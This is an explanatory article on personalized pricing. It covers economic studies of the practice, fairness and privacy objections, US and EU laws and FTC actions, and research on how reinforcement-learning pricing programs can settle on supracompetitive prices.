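How many customers paid less depends on the comparison price. None of the personal prices was below the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging. Dubé and Misra use $327, the most profitable single price, because they expect a company to find that price eventually, with or without personal data. That assumption is reasonable, but ZipRecruiter settled on $249. Compared with charging everyone $249, the capped personal prices lowered consumer surplus by 11 percent.

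The researchers also calculated the effects of a law restricting the data, using all 62 combinations of six kinds of customer information that they considered possible. Every one left consumers with less surplus than the best single price, and the mildest left them with 87 percent of it. Customers did worse when the company could use only job benefits than when it could also use the type of company and the number of openings, so a ban on particular kinds of data could backfire. A ban on all personalized pricing would have protected total consumer surplus in every case they tried, provided the company charged the same $327.

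A simple sum of consumers' gains and losses counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it. Smaller firms and those hiring part-time staff tended to get lower quotes, while larger firms with generous benefits got higher ones. When the researchers used the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to customers with little surplus, consumers gained 39 percent even without the cap. The geometric mean, which gives those customers less extra weight, showed a gain of about 1 percent. However, the customers were businesses, so little can be inferred about rich and poor households. The study also didn't account for competition or any backlash from customers who discover what others pay.

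### Taxi rides and groceries

Newer studies have looked at ordinary consumers, though in simulations built on real transactions. Nicholas Buchholz and four other economists used 1.9 million ride requests from 2016 to 2018 on Liftago, a Prague app where taxi drivers bid for each trip. They estimated how each rider weighs money against waiting time, then calculated what would happen if the app set prices itself. They summarize the results in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*

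If Liftago replaced the auction with its own price for each trip, the same for every rider, its profits would nearly triple. Consumer surplus would fall by a third and drivers' profits by about 75 percent, assuming no drivers left. Personalizing those prices would then raise the app's profits by a further 8 percent and drivers' by 13 percent, and lower consumer surplus by 2 to 3 percent. In this market, the app's power to set prices does far more harm than its use of personal data. About 62.5 percent of riders would do better with personalized prices than with the app's uniform ones. Riders most sensitive to price and waiting would see their surplus nearly triple, while those least sensitive to both would lose about half of theirs.

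Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* that Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano found a similar split in groceries. They simulated personal prices using the 2018 purchases of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one US supermarket. Profit rose by 7.1 percent and 84.1 percent of shoppers gained, but the rest lost more than those shoppers gained, so total consumer surplus fell. The model has no competing supermarkets, and competition might have limited those losses.

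In all three studies, most buyers gain but buyers as a group lose. The five-buyer shop has no such majority, but a simple example shows how this can happen. If eight people save $1 each and two pay $6 more each, 80 percent of them gain, but the group pays $4 more in total. A company can therefore truthfully say that most of its customers benefit even when critics are right that consumers lose overall.

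### Objections that don't depend on the average price

Some critics would object even if average prices fell. Groundwork Collaborative argues in *Your Data, Their Profit*, its August 2026 testimony to the US Senate, that charging people different prices for the same item because of their data is unfair by definition. The economist Cochrane (2026) replies in *Price discrimination by needless complexity* that a store must charge some customers more than marginal cost to pay its rent, and that the people who like the product most might fairly cover more of that rent.

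The five-buyer shop shows when he is right. Suppose its rent is $20. With a single price it earns $15 and has to close. With the three prices in the table it earns $21 and stays open, and its customers keep $4 of surplus that would not otherwise exist. But if the rent is $10, the shop can stay open with a single price, and most of what it gains from personal prices is money its customers would have kept. Cochrane adds that consumers also own shares through their pension funds, but they don't own them equally. The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in 2015 that moving money from consumers to shareholders generally increases inequality.

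Cochrane also relies on the standard result that perfect price discrimination is efficient, which is correct for a single market. In *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm*, Matsushima (2026) models shoppers who spend a fixed budget across two markets. Personalized prices in the first market leave shoppers less money for the second, and total surplus falls when budgets are tight enough.

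The problem of **urgent need** is harder to answer. A parent who needs fever medicine at midnight reacts little to price, and so does a rich person who doesn't check it. Under the markup rule, both get the higher price. CCIA points out that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, so personal discounts may help the poor. They often do, but Nordqvist notes that people with similar earnings can differ in how urgently they need something and what alternatives they have. The software may classify a poor family with no car and only one shop nearby as insensitive to price.

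Defenders can also say that higher prices get scarce goods to people in a hurry. The Prague study suggests that doing this takes little personal data. If the app charged every rider more for a faster pickup and let each choose, it would earn most of what it could gain from knowing individual riders' impatience. That knowledge raised profit by only about 1 percent, but also knowing how much each rider minds a high price brought the gain to 8 percent. A company therefore has a much stronger motive to collect data on price sensitivity, which is the more troubling kind.

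Prices can also track **race or poverty** without anyone intending it. Human sellers have done this deliberately. In a 2004 study by the economist John List, cited by Dubé and Misra, sports-card dealers used minority status to estimate what a buyer would pay. Leaving race out of the software doesn't solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. In the ZipRecruiter data, the customer's state was the most informative kind of data. When the researchers simulated a ban on some variables, they assumed that the company would estimate the banned variables from the ones it could still use. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026) recommends testing data and algorithms for bias and adding stronger safeguards for essential products. Software is easier to test than a dealer's hunch, but a company that tests for racial bias has to know or guess its customers' race, which creates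 a privacy problem.

The **privacy** objection applies even to people who get a discount. A shopper may not want a grocer to infer that she is pregnant or short of money, even if her bill goes down. If she starts avoiding certain searches or purchases to hide this, she is worse off in a way that the surplus figures don't include. The usual reply is that customers can agree to the exchange, as they do with loyalty cards, but this answers the objection only to the extent that they understand what they have agreed to.

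Fear of losing customers' trust can restrain companies, but it can also push them to hide what they do. ZipRecruiter's managers chose the $499 cap partly to avoid angering customers. Combe (2019), in *Towards personalised pricing in the digital era?*, warns that customers distrust prices when they don't know the criteria behind them, and then advises companies to use "subtle and indirect practices" such as targeted discounts. The five-buyer shop could post a price of $10 for everyone and send out coupons worth $2, $4, $6 and $8. Four of its five customers would think they had a bargain, and the shop would still take all $25. Future of Privacy Forum therefore recommends that personal discounts start from a real baseline price. A real baseline matters even more where the law exempts discounts, because otherwise the shop could make every personal price count as a discount by posting a $10 price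 that almost nobody pays.

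## Laws on personal data in prices

No US federal law bans personalized pricing. In 2025, New York passed the first state law aimed at it, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey followed in 2026. Some of these laws require a notice, others forbid the practice, and a few restrict the data or equipment a seller can use. Most make an exception for discounts, and much of their effect depends on how broad that exception is.

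| Law or bill | What it covers | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Most online and other distance sales | Notice | In force since May 2022 |
| New York State, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Most businesses | Notice | In force since November 10, 2025 |
| Maryland, Protection From Predatory Pricing Act | Food from large stores and delivery services | Ban on higher personal prices | In force since October 1, 2026 |
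| Seattle ordinance | Groceries | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-130 | Retailers and delivery services; other online sellers | Ban for the former, notice for the latter | Signed; applies from July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Groceries and household goods | Ban | Signed; applies from August 1, 2027 |
| New York City, Introduction 891 | Goods and services generally | Ban | Passed November 12, 2026; no reported signature |
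| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Goods and services generally | Ban, replacing the 2025 notice | Passed June 4, 2026; no reported signature |

### Notices

New York's 2025 act lets businesses set a consumer's price using an algorithm and the consumer's personal data if they display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must appear on or near the price, in lettering the average consumer can easily see, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The act exempts insurers, other regulated financial firms, and some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). The law firm Proskauer reports in *Your Data, Your Price*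 that the notice has since appeared in food delivery apps.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the act took effect. In its complaint, it called the notice a misleading "government-scripted opinion" and said the law rested on a "speculative fear" that retailers use data to overcharge people (National Retail Federation, 2025). The First Amendment limits the government's power to make businesses say things. But under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require a seller to give purely factual and uncontroversial information if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as preventing deception.

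Judge Jed Rakoff applied that test and dismissed the suit on October 8, 2025. He held that the notice was factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to the state's interest in transparency, according to the law firm Benesch. The retailers appealed. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief National Retail Federation v. James Second Circuit* (2026), from the country's largest business lobby, argues for strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the retailers win on that point, Connecticut's notice will also be harder to defend.

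The New York notice is literally true whenever the act requires it. The retailers' stronger argument is about what the notice implies, because a shopper who sees it beside a discounted price may think she is being overcharged.

Connecticut's notice instead reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The rule applies to online sellers that the state's retail ban doesn't cover. According to Greenberg Traurig, they need no notice if the price is discounted or is a genuine market price. The wording tells the buyer more than New York's does, but the rule is easier to avoid. If the five-buyer shop from the previous section moved online with its $10 list price and four personal coupons, New York would probably require a notice on the four coupon prices. Connecticut might require none, because four of the prices are discounts and the fifth is the list price.

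The European Union has imposed a similar duty since May 2022. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, a trader selling at a distance must tell consumers before they buy if it personalized the price through automated decision-making. The trader doesn't have to say which data it used or whether the price went up. Prices that change only with demand need no notice. The duty also doesn't cover passenger transport, including airline tickets and taxi rides, which attract much of the suspicion of personalized pricing in the United States.

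*Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) suggests that buyers who see such a notice could use a private browsing window or a virtual private network (which hides the user's location), go to a retailer that doesn't personalize prices, or not buy. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shoppers to compare prices, take screenshots and report missing notices to the attorney general.

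A private window may hide a shopper's browsing history, but not the data in a loyalty account she has to log in to. New York's notice also doesn't show her what other people pay. Most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid less with personal prices than with the most profitable single price, yet they would have seen the same notice as everyone else.

The evidence that notices change behavior is thin. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that 72 percent of recent Instacart users in a September 2025 Consumer Reports survey said they did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason. Research cited by the FTC found that people judge prices less fair when sellers tailor them to individuals rather than to broader groups. Both measured opinions, and people often buy things at prices they resent. In a laboratory experiment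 in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, found that disclosures had limited effects on consumers. No published study appears to have compared what New Yorkers bought before and after they began seeing notices.

Notices may change sellers' behavior more than buyers'. A grocer that had to print the notice beside its milk might give up personal prices to avoid embarrassment. Instacart stopped its price tests after bad publicity, without a court order. A missing notice is also easier to prosecute than an unfair price, though the state still has to find out that the seller used personal data.

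### Bans on personal prices for groceries

Maryland's act covers food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and services that deliver food from these stores or other sellers. These businesses may not use personal data to charge a particular consumer more for food that is exempt from sales tax. They also may not use data on race or other legally protected traits in a way that denies someone an advantage other customers get.

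The exceptions are broad and include promotions, offers to keep a customer, loyalty programs, subscriptions, corrections of pricing errors, and differences that reflect costs or local supply and demand. A store can also offer special prices to people who agree to provide their data in exchange, according to DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026).

An earlier version of one prohibition covered higher prices for a "group of consumers", but the legislature removed those words. The removal could matter a lot because pricing software often sets one price for a group of similar people. A store that charged more to everyone it had labeled a rushed parent might argue that it had not singled out any one consumer.

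Only the attorney general's office can enforce the act, and shoppers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for repeat offenders. The office must first give a store 45 days to fix a violation, and can't act on that violation if the store fixes it in time. Shoppers rarely see each other's prices, so a store that breaks the law has a fair chance of never being caught.

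New Jersey's act is stricter on most of these points. It applies whenever an algorithm uses personal data to set, adjust or recommend a price and individuals or groups pay different amounts as a result. Besides groceries, it covers paper products, cleaning supplies, health and beauty products and pet food, but not restaurant meals. Sellers can still charge different prices to reflect reasonable differences in cost, but they can change those prices only once every 24 hours. They can also offer discounts if they publish the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. Qualifying loyalty discounts are separately exempt.

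New Jersey's attorney general can seek court orders and damages, and shoppers can also sue. The act is the first state law on personalized pricing to allow private suits, according to Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*. A violation also counts as consumer fraud under New Jersey law, so a shopper who wins may be able to recover three times her losses. That is only a few dollars for one carton of eggs, so private suits are a serious threat mainly if many shoppers can join together. They would still need evidence of how the store set its prices.

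Seattle's council voted 7 to 2 to pass its own ban on grocery stores using personal data to set prices, according to KIRO 7's *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data* (2026). The ordinance requires stores to post prices clearly and make them equally available, according to Wixey's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'* (2026). Stores may not use data such as browsing history and demographic traits.

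Lawmakers started with food because nobody can do without it. Critics of the Maryland act argue that supermarkets compete hard and that nobody has observed the harm the act is meant to prevent. The evidence on groceries is inconclusive because Instacart's price differences may have been random and the supermarket simulation left out competing stores.

### General bans

Connecticut's ban on surveillance pricing applies to retail sellers and delivery services regardless of what they sell. It prohibits customized prices for a consumer or group that are based even partly on personal data collected through technology. Its exclusions resemble Maryland's and include specified discounts, loyalty programs, offers to win or keep customers, and justifiable differences in cost or market conditions.

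New York City's bill goes further, covering services as well as goods, online and in stores. The council approved it 44 to 5, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The bill targets algorithms that use personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, and exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent". Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. Under the city charter, a bill becomes law without the mayor's signature if he takes no action within 30 days of receiving it.

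In support of the bill, the council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said, without proof so far, that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley notes that lawmakers are acting despite limited public evidence that companies use surveillance pricing widely. They have some reason to, since the companies hold most of the evidence, but this also means that nobody can say how many prices these bans will change.

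New York State's One Fair Price Act would prohibit surveillance pricing across most of the economy. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act*, the bill's definition of personal data excludes location data that a customer knowingly shares so that a company can calculate trip length or local demand. Uber could therefore still charge more for a ride from a crowded stadium. The bill also exempts certain insurance activities, prices that depend on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws require.

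The attorney general could seek refunds for customers and penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation. The maximum for each later violation would be $20,000 or the profit from that violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Legislators removed a provision that would have let consumers sue. The bill would also replace the 2025 notice with one for dynamic prices. Companies whose algorithms change prices more than once a day would have to say how often prices can change and what drives them.

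Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to act on the bill. She could sign it on condition that the legislature amends it in 2027, and its supporters fear she would use the amendments to weaken it. Elsewhere, more than 50 bills were pending in 26 states in August, according to Lent and colleagues. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that covered both prices and pay. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the White House's preference for light regulation. DLA Piper questions how effective such challenges would be when Congress has not passed a law that overrides state laws.

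### Existing consumer law

The FTC already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On August 19, 2026, it proposed a policy on how it would apply that section to personalized prices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decision. The FTC argues that people expect a price on a shelf or a product page to be the same for everyone at that moment. A seller that secretly personalizes the price misleads them, and this affects their decisions because they could have gone elsewhere had they known. A seller also misleads a customer by letting her believe that her price is a reward for loyalty when it is a higher price based on her income.

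A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The higher price is the harm, and secrecy makes it hard to avoid. The FTC adds that sellers could achieve any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding it. That is probably true of a student discount, but it is less clear for a coupon that works only because other customers don't know about it.

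Under the FTC's proposal, a seller should disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data used. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough, but it would probably be enough to tell a customer that the price reflects her willingness to pay, as estimated from her past purchases on the same account. New York's standard sentence mentions an algorithm and personal data but neither the basis for the price nor the type of data, so a seller could comply with New York law without disclosing everything the FTC proposes.

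The FTC's examples include a grocer that charges more to deliver milk to a home with several children, a hotel that charges more because a guest is traveling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more because the user has no rival apps on her phone. Each would raise concerns if the seller didn't disclose it adequately. The agency takes no position on whether such prices can be unfair when the seller explains them fully, so a hotel that told the guest why her room cost more might be safe under this policy.

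The argument also depends on what consumers expect. The FTC accepts that prices for insurance and credit vary from person to person because risk varies. If personal prices became normal in supermarkets, shoppers might stop expecting a common price, and it would be harder to show that stores had misled them by not disclosing the practice.

The policy would not bind the courts or the public, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case. The comment period ran until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and the policy was still a proposal in late October. The policy could matter even if the FTC brings few cases because, as Lent and colleagues point out, many state consumer laws use Section 5 as a guide to what is unfair or deceptive, and consumers can generally sue under those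 laws.

States can also use existing laws. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a suit by several California district attorneys, who alleged that its app showed people lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. California's attorney general is now examining how the state's privacy act applies to personalized pricing, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

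On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. The companies must say whether prices vary with a person's data or loyalty program membership, and which inputs, tools and procedures they use. Those that rely on gig workers must answer similar questions about pay, including whether offers depend on a worker's phone use or the offers the worker accepted before. All nine companies must respond within 45 days of receiving the orders, which is around mid-December.

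The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In an earlier study, the FTC questioned suppliers of pricing tools, but it now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from that study (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The new study could provide a record of which data went into which price, which outside tests have lacked. However, the agency hasn't said publicly when it will release its findings, and its chairman closed the previous study without releasing the full results.

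### Limits on data and shelf labels

Some rules apply before the seller sets a price. The One Fair Price Act would ban companies from collecting, keeping or selling personal data for surveillance pricing. In New Jersey, a store that uses a shopper's data to give her a permitted discount can't use that data for anything else without her consent. Rules like these could be easier to enforce than a ban on the price itself, because data brokers' contracts and company databases leave records.

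The main European limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation. A seller needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data to set prices, and must tell people what it uses their data for. The regulation also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions, such as when they explicitly consent. European data-protection authorities have said that personalized prices could have such effects if they are high enough to shut someone out of a product or service. A small increase, such as 50 cents on a coffee, almost certainly would not meet that standard.

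In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A court might apply the same reasoning to a supplier that scores people's willingness to pay, although the effect on the customer would still have to be significant.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add specific rules. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 on topics that included unfair personalization, and it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work program. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act can't affect prices for some time.

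New Jersey's act also bars stores from installing new **electronic shelf labels** for a year from February 1, 2027, except to repair or replace existing ones. A state agency will study the labels in the meantime. These small screens let a store change its prices in seconds, but every shopper in the aisle sees the same price, so the labels allow dynamic pricing. To personalize prices, the store would need another tool, such as a coupon on the shopper's phone. Kroger, a supermarket chain, uses digital labels to change prices quickly but says it does not use personal data to do so. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* that New York's legislators did not restrict the labels.

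### The loyalty coupon and the dispute over discounts

Suppose Rosa used to buy a $9 bag of coffee every two weeks at a large supermarket but has stopped. The store's software detects this from her loyalty-card history, predicts that $2 off would bring her back and sends her a coupon. Her neighbor still buys the coffee regularly, so he gets no coupon and pays $9.

New York's 2025 act allows the store to send the coupon but probably requires it to put the notice beside the $7 price, because the duty depends on how the store set the price, not on whether the price went up or down. The store could argue that the price is still $9 and the coupon is separate.

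The coupon is almost certainly legal in Maryland, because it lowers Rosa's price and the act exempts promotions, loyalty programs and offers meant to keep customers. The neighbor pays more than Rosa because of what the store knows about both of them, but he pays the ordinary shelf price.

New Jersey's act restricts the store more. Rosa and her neighbor pay different prices because an algorithm used personal data, so the coupon needs an exemption. If the store announces that any member who hasn't bought coffee for 60 days gets $2 off, and honors that for everyone, the coupon should qualify. If the software picks Rosa based on a prediction that customers can't see, the store has no published condition to cite and would have to show that the coupon is a qualifying loyalty discount.

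Retail and technology trade groups say that laws like these threaten discounts that customers want. According to DLA Piper, they warn that Maryland's act could discourage personalized coupons and markdowns on food about to expire, and that stores might respond with more uniform and possibly higher prices. The example of expiring food is weak because the ban doesn't apply to a store that cuts the price of yesterday's bread for everyone, which requires no personal data.

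Supporters reply that the exemptions protect real discounts. This is largely true in Maryland, where some retailers said the amended act leaves room for discounts. But the same exemptions would cover the five-buyer shop's coupons, so the act does little about personalized prices offered as discounts.

In New Jersey, and in New York if Hochul signs the One Fair Price Act, the reply holds for discounts with published conditions but much less for coupons that software targets at individuals. Greenberg Traurig says the New York bill may let most businesses offer loyalty members only uniform benefits, with some room to use a customer's history in the company's own system. The trade groups are right that this would end some discounts. In the five-buyer shop, the people willing to pay $4 and $2 would lose their coupons and buy nothing at a single price of $6. The other three would each pay $6 instead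 of $10, $8 and $6, so buyers as a group would keep more of their money.

The FTC's proposed policy statement on personalized pricing would require a full disclosure for personal coupons and loyalty offers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) notes that the FTC has not said where a legitimate loyalty discount ends and exploitative personalization begins. The most practical way to draw that line is to require stores to publish the conditions for a discount, because shoppers can then check whether they qualify and regulators can check whether the store honored the conditions. Under that rule, however, some shoppers may never receive discounts that a store would otherwise have sent them personally.

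## How independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high

The laws in the previous section deal with sellers that know a lot about their customers, but a seller can also overcharge without any personal data if its rivals don't undercut it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that two pricing programs in a simulated market could reach supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive level). Nobody had told the programs to do this, and they couldn't communicate. Researchers call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, and in much of the later work on it they try to explain, extend or refute that experiment.

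### Why a rival might not undercut

Suppose two online shops sell the same phone case. Each makes a profit of $10 a day if both charge a high price, and $6 if both charge the competitive price. If one shop undercuts the other while the other's price is still high, it makes $16 that day.

If the shops competed only once, each would undercut the other. But they compete every day, and each can respond to what the other did the day before. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy.

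Whether it works depends on how much the shops care about later profits. Let d be the weight on the next day's profit, so that if d is 0.9, a dollar tomorrow counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the day after as 81 cents. Write πC for the daily profit from colluding, πD for the profit from undercutting and πN for the profit from competing. Keeping the price high is worth πC + dπC + d²πC and so on, which adds up to πC/(1 − d). Undercutting earns πD once and πN every day after that. A shop therefore does at least as well by keeping its price high if

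πC/(1 − d) ≥ πD + dπN/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and solving for d gives the patience condition:

d ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

For the phone cases, this is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6), so d must be at least 0.6.

| Weight on the next day's profit (d) | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | $22 |
| 0.6 | $25 | $25 |
| 0.9 | $100 | $70 |

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high for this reason without any agreement. People find it hard to achieve. According to a 2013 survey that Calvano and colleagues quote, human sellers in laboratory experiments often managed it in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups. Some later experiments found more of it.

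Software might make high prices easier to sustain. A program that changes its price every few minutes will face its rival's response almost at once, so the next round's profit is worth nearly as much as this round's and d is close to 1. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Denicolò, Calvano and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the early reasons for concern, and also gives the skeptics' reply that coordinating on a price is very difficult, especially with many different firms. The patience condition shows when high prices can last, but the same two shops could also charge the competitive price forever, and the condition can't predict which they will do.

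### How Q-learning works

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that dates from 1989. The programmer specifies the goal, here profit, and what the program can observe. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation (or state) it might face and a column for each action it can take, here a price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the prices with the highest estimates afterward, with later profits weighted by d.

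In the phone-case example, the state could be the two prices that the shops charged yesterday. With only a high and a low price available, there are four states and eight cells. Each day the program finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It then sees its profit and the new state, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate in the new state)

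The learning rate, α, sets how far one result can move an estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and d is 0.9. Both shops charged the high price yesterday, and the program's estimate for undercutting in that state is $90. It undercuts and earns $16. The other shop now cuts its price too, so the program's best estimate in the new state is $60, the value of earning $6 a day forever. The estimate for undercutting falls to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (16 + 0.9 × 60) = $88.

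So the estimate fell even though the shop had just had its most profitable possible day. If this kept happening, the estimate would fall toward $70. Keeping the price high forever is worth $100, so the program would stop undercutting. The program contains no rule about retaliation. Its table only records that a price cut leads to a state in which profits are low. This happens only if the other shop's program has already learned to respond to price cuts.

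Like a simple bandit method, the program explores by sometimes charging a random price. In the main version of the 2020 experiment, the share of random prices started at 100 percent and fell to about two thirds after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

With enough exploration, Q-learning will find the best policy in an environment that stays the same. A rival that is also learning keeps changing the environment, so this guarantee no longer applies, and researchers have to run the programs to see what prices they end up charging.

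### The 2020 experiment

The simulated market had two firms, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Calvano and colleagues used logit demand, a standard formula in which the cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take every customer, and some people buy nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of potential customers is

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and it stored both firms' prices from the previous round. That makes 225 states and 3,375 cells. The researchers set d at 0.95, well above the level of about 0.4 that the patience condition requires here.

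They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range, sessions lasted 850,000 rounds on average.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain, Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is the firms' average profit at the end, πN is their profit if they compete, and πM is their profit at the monopoly price. The gain is 0 if the firms compete and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent, and in the main version it was 85 percent. A typical final price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit gain was higher than two thirds because profit rises little over the last third of that range.

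The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. It also fell when the firms had different costs or when demand varied at random, and it dropped below 60 percent when one firm kept entering and leaving the market.

High prices alone don't show collusion as many economists define it. Under the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, firms collude only if they reward one another for keeping prices high and punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested the programs under conditions where punishment could not work. When the programs had no memory of past prices, the profit gain was small. With d at 0.35, it was 16 percent, and rounding prices to the 15 available could account for most of that.

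In the best-known test, the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn the most in that round. After that, both programs set prices as they had learned to. In the next round the other program cut its price too, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

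Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a punishment followed by a return to cooperation. No pair used a grim trigger, probably because random exploration would eventually have set it off and left both firms stuck at low prices. When the forced cut was small, both prices fell further in the next round before recovering. The researchers argue that this would be unlikely if the system were merely settling back to its resting point.

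### Punishment, poor learning or coincidence

Other researchers have reproduced the high prices but disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the programs keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. If so, a cleverer rival can't profit by undercutting, and the high prices may last. Another is that the programs have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, in which case better software could bring prices down.

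A program can fail to learn because it updates its profit estimate only for the price it has just charged. If undercutting did badly the few times it was tried, its estimated profit may stay too low for the program to try it again. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared programs of this kind with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. Neither kind gave any weight to future profits, so the threat of a price war could not affect them. Only the programs that considered every price ended up at competitive prices.

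Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, reached a similar view by simulating battery operators whose programs quickly arrived at apparently collusive decisions. They argue that too little exploration can cause this, even without sophisticated algorithms.

Pricing software that ignores rivals can make a related mistake. If both phone-case shops happen to raise their prices at the same time, neither loses many customers, because there is no cheaper shop to go to. Each program then underestimates the elasticity of demand, so its markup rule sets a higher price.

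Prices can also stay high because two programs' errors become correlated by accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) demonstrates this with a simple game. Alice and Bob each have $2, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 80 percent, and they split it equally. If both invest, each ends up with $3.60, and if neither does, each has $2. If only Alice invests, she gets $1.80 and Bob gets $3.80. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, just as undercutting is better for a shop on any one day.

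Banchio and Mantegazza had two Q-learning programs without memory play this game repeatedly, and both invested most of the time. While both are investing, an occasional random experiment with keeping the money pays well, so one program eventually switches to keeping it. The other soon does the same, and both now get only $2. Because they are constantly keeping the money, their estimates of what that pays fall fast. They rarely try investing, so their estimates of what investing pays still reflect the time when both were doing it. Both therefore go back to investing at about the same moment, and the cycle repeats.

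Neither program can punish the other, because neither has a record of what the other did. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect spontaneous coupling. It disappears if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed. It also disappears if they explore enough, which in this version of the game means choosing at random at least two thirds of the time, assuming both programs start with the same estimates.

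Identical programs can also try the same prices at the same time, so neither ever gets data on what happens when it alone is cheaper. This may explain a result in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). When two copies of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm with no randomness in its choices, competed with each other, the market price stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

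Theory alone can't determine which explanation applies to the 2020 programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms settle on high prices with a grim trigger, and others under which they do so without punishment. Xu and Zhao (2024) attribute the high prices to insufficient learning. They prove that in a broad class of symmetric games, including price competition, only competitive outcomes are stable in the long run when learners keep making occasional random choices.

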